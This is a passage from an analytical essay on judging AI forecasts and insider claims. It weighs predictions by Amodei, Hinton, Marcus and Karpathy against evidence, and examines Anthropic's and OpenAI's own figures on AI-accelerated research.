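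At the same event, Amodei made a much larger forecast. He was perhaps 70% or 80% confident that within two to four years, between March 2027 and March 2029, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. He later told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is generous, because at 14 ECI points a year, two years of progress is 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

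In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, made the boldest of the three predictions. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The fuller wording on MRIquestions includes "It might be ten years", a hedge that people often leave out. A commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* calculated that the longer deadline would fall in November 2026.

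The economist Joshua Gans separates Hinton's forecast about diagnosing images, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which was not. In 2025, American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology, and the average radiologist earned $520,000. Most radiology AI models detect one condition in one kind of image. Regulators require new approval when a developer retrains a model, and insurers fear that a single error could harm many patients at once.

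Diagnosis also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. If AI did all of it instantly, each radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many cases, and hospitals would still need all of them if cases rose by half. Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly and had only image analysis in mind. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he maintains that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

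### A sceptic's scorecard

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, also made predictions with deadlines, which he sorted by confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. A year later, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

Marcus's most successful prediction was that there would be no AGI in 2025, whereas Elon Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. But many of Marcus's other predictions would have come true in almost any year. In at least nine of the 17, he predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, hallucinations (false claims that a model states confidently) or limited regulation. He also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and one of his readers objected that even 5% to 10% in a single year would be massive.

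A correct prediction supports one side only if the other side thought it less likely. Suppose Marcus gave hallucinations a 99% chance of persisting and an enthusiast gave them 95%. If they persist, the result favours Marcus by 0.99 to 0.95, which is very weak evidence. His prediction also includes no rate, so it would still be correct if models hallucinated a tenth as often as before.

Marcus's score of 16 out of 17 (94%) leaves out eight predictions that he made with medium or low confidence. One was that valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose sharply that year. Reporting high-confidence predictions separately is reasonable, as long as readers don't take 94% as his score for the whole list. The predictions also weren't scored by anyone independent. Critics like Marcus, who thanked 50,000 subscribers at the end of his list, have an audience to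 keep, just as companies have investors to keep.

A success rate means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 48% success rate is about half of Marcus's, but its forecasts may have been harder.

### How both sides claim a win

Each of these predictions has a wording loose enough for supporters and critics to reach opposite verdicts without disputing a single fact.

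| Prediction | Evidence that it failed | Evidence that it came true |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 | Most firms reported no effect on earnings from AI | Coding agents changed how some companies produced software |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | The share of merged code across Anthropic was about half | Some Anthropic teams reached 90% |
| Hinton: AI does better than radiologists in five or ten years | Demand for radiologists reached a record in 2025 | AI detects some conditions well |
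| Marcus: agents stay "far from reliable" in 2025 | Some expert programmers were relying on agents by December | The best agent failed 97.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index |

Marcus made an exception for "very narrow use cases" but didn't say whether coding was one of them, and whether he was right depends on that. His list for the previous year had predicted "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5", which would have been wrong only if OpenAI had released the model and people had liked it. A critic of that list usefully suggested writing down the opposite of each prediction and checking which version fits the year better. This didn't settle the argument, since another reader went through the same predictions and agreed with Marcus on nearly all of them.

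Even the word "agent" is ambiguous. In October 2025 Willison (2025) accepted that 2025 had been the year of agents. The next day he found an interview in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said agents would take a decade. Willison noticed that Karpathy was using a different definition of "agent", something like an employee or an intern.

### What changed Karpathy's mind?

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him what was holding agents back. Karpathy replied that "they just don't work" as substitutes for employees. He said they couldn't remember what people told them or operate a computer properly. Yet in the same interview he called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day.

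Andrej Karpathy had just finished nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small version of ChatGPT from start to finish. He said coding agents were "not net useful" for most of the project. For example, he had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. The agents did help with routine code and with translating part of the program into a language he knew less well, where he had tests to catch mistakes.

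Andrej Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Part of the contrast comes from a change of standard. In October he was judging agents as employees, but in January he was describing code that he still checked himself, and he advised programmers to watch the models "like a hawk". In his post, quoted at length in a Hacker News discussion started by bigwheels (2026), he complained that agents made wrong assumptions and wrote bloated code, much as he had in October. He now considered them "a net huge improvement" anyway. This doesn't show that agents had met the employee standard, so it isn't a retraction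 of his ten-year forecast.

Karpathy may also have been working on easier code by then, since nanochat was unusual by design. But in March 2026 he had an agent work on nanochat's training, as Willison notes. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster when he combined them. The project was the same, but this task suited an agent better because a program can measure training time automatically but can't easily measure whether code is elegant.

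Better models are the most likely reason for the change in Karpathy's coding. In October he preferred GPT-5 Pro for hard questions. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November and GPT-5.2 soon afterwards, and he attributed the change to models being more coherent and persistent over long tasks. The security start-up described earlier reported a similar jump after Opus 4.5. Karpathy's account is one programmer's impression, and developers have misjudged their own speed before, but he also changed his behaviour by handing over most of his coding to the models.

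Karpathy's incentives make his account more believable. He had publicly called agents "slop" a few months earlier, so praising them risked some embarrassment. He joined Anthropic only in May 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports. What he has said about Claude since then deserves less weight than what he said in January.

### What companies report about their own research

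If AI were speeding up AI research, AI companies would see it first. Three of their figures concern this directly, but all are easy to overinterpret.

Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic can overstate how much more productive it makes engineers. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80%. But if those 400 lines are worth only as much to the company as 50 of her own, the value of her output has risen by half, even though she merges five times as many lines. Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader replied that this would require the quality of merged code to have fallen a long way, and expected at least a fourfold gain.

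According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading still involves human supervision, and Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. Relying on them is a serious weakness, since the AI judge in the Remote Labor Index gave newer models two to three times the scores that people did.

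Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of development. The two findings are compatible. If Claude leads a share s of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does that share instantly while people do the rest one step after another at their old speed, the whole runs

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. With s at 26% this is 1.35. Claude would have to lead half the work, and finish it in no time at all, before the pace doubled. The missing doubling also fits Redwood Research's guess better than the reader's fourfold gain, although a company's pace depends on computing power as well as on its engineers.

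OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the definition and made the measurements. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. Agents therefore completed less than half of the successful tasks unaided, and an even smaller share of all tasks of that length. If they succeeded at 60% of them, for instance, they completed fewer than 30% without help. Such a system may deserve to be called an intern, but the claim depends heavily on the definition allowing human direction.

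### Faster than before and slower than expected

In September 2026 Amodei described progress as "drastically faster". Two months earlier Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Both statements can be true, because Amodei was describing speed, while Zuckerberg was comparing agents' progress with his own expectations.

Amodei and Zuckerberg were also drawing on different evidence, since neither can see inside the other's lab. Amodei can see Anthropic's models before their release, and he runs a company full of programmers, whose work suits agents better than almost any other kind. Zuckerberg can see Meta's own models and how far agents have progressed in a company with a large consumer business.

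Amodei and Zuckerberg both had reasons to say what they did. In September Amodei was urging the industry to coordinate its pace, and that argument is stronger if progress is fast. Anthropic also filed to go public that year. Zuckerberg's remark is more credible because it was awkward for Meta, which was spending enormous sums on AI. But it could also help excuse Meta if its agents were behind its competitors'.

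Public measures gave Amodei's claim little support that September, when the ECI record was still on trend. The record jumped in November, as one might expect if he had seen something unusual coming, but Epoch AI's change of method makes the jump hard to interpret. Anthropic itself also did not find a sustained doubling, which limits how large a change "drastically" can describe in its research.

### When access outweighs incentive

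Insiders' claims deserve the most weight when they are about something insiders can measure now and outsiders can't. Anthropic knows how much of its merged code Claude writes, so its published figure deserves more trust than an outsider's guess. Inside access helps much less with predicting the future or judging other people's jobs. Hinton understood neural networks as well as anyone and still misjudged how they would affect radiology, and Altman couldn't tell from his knowledge of unreleased agents how quickly other companies would benefit from them.

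The form of a claim matters too. Redwood Research believes precise, non-speculative statements in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, because they go through more checks before publication. It puts much less trust in Amodei's offhand remarks. A figure published with its definition is also easier to prove wrong than a vague phrase like "drastically faster". Anthropic has a further reason to be accurate, since its plans for reducing AI risks depend partly on people believing what it says about its models.

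Claims by experts and companies deserve more weight when they include unflattering details. Anthropic's index is more believable because the company also reported that its pace hadn't doubled, and OpenAI's intern is easier to assess because we know how often its agents needed help. An insider who reports only favourable numbers may be right, but readers can't tell what she left out.

Outsiders can test a model once the company releases it, often within months of an insider's claim about it. Readers can therefore give the claim some provisional weight and set a date for checking it. Altman's claim in December 2026 that progress had accelerated deserves little weight for now, because he named no measure. If he had seen much stronger models, OpenAI's releases in the first half of 2027 should be well above the earlier trend, measured on the same scale. If they only match the trend, his next claim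 of acceleration should carry even less weight.
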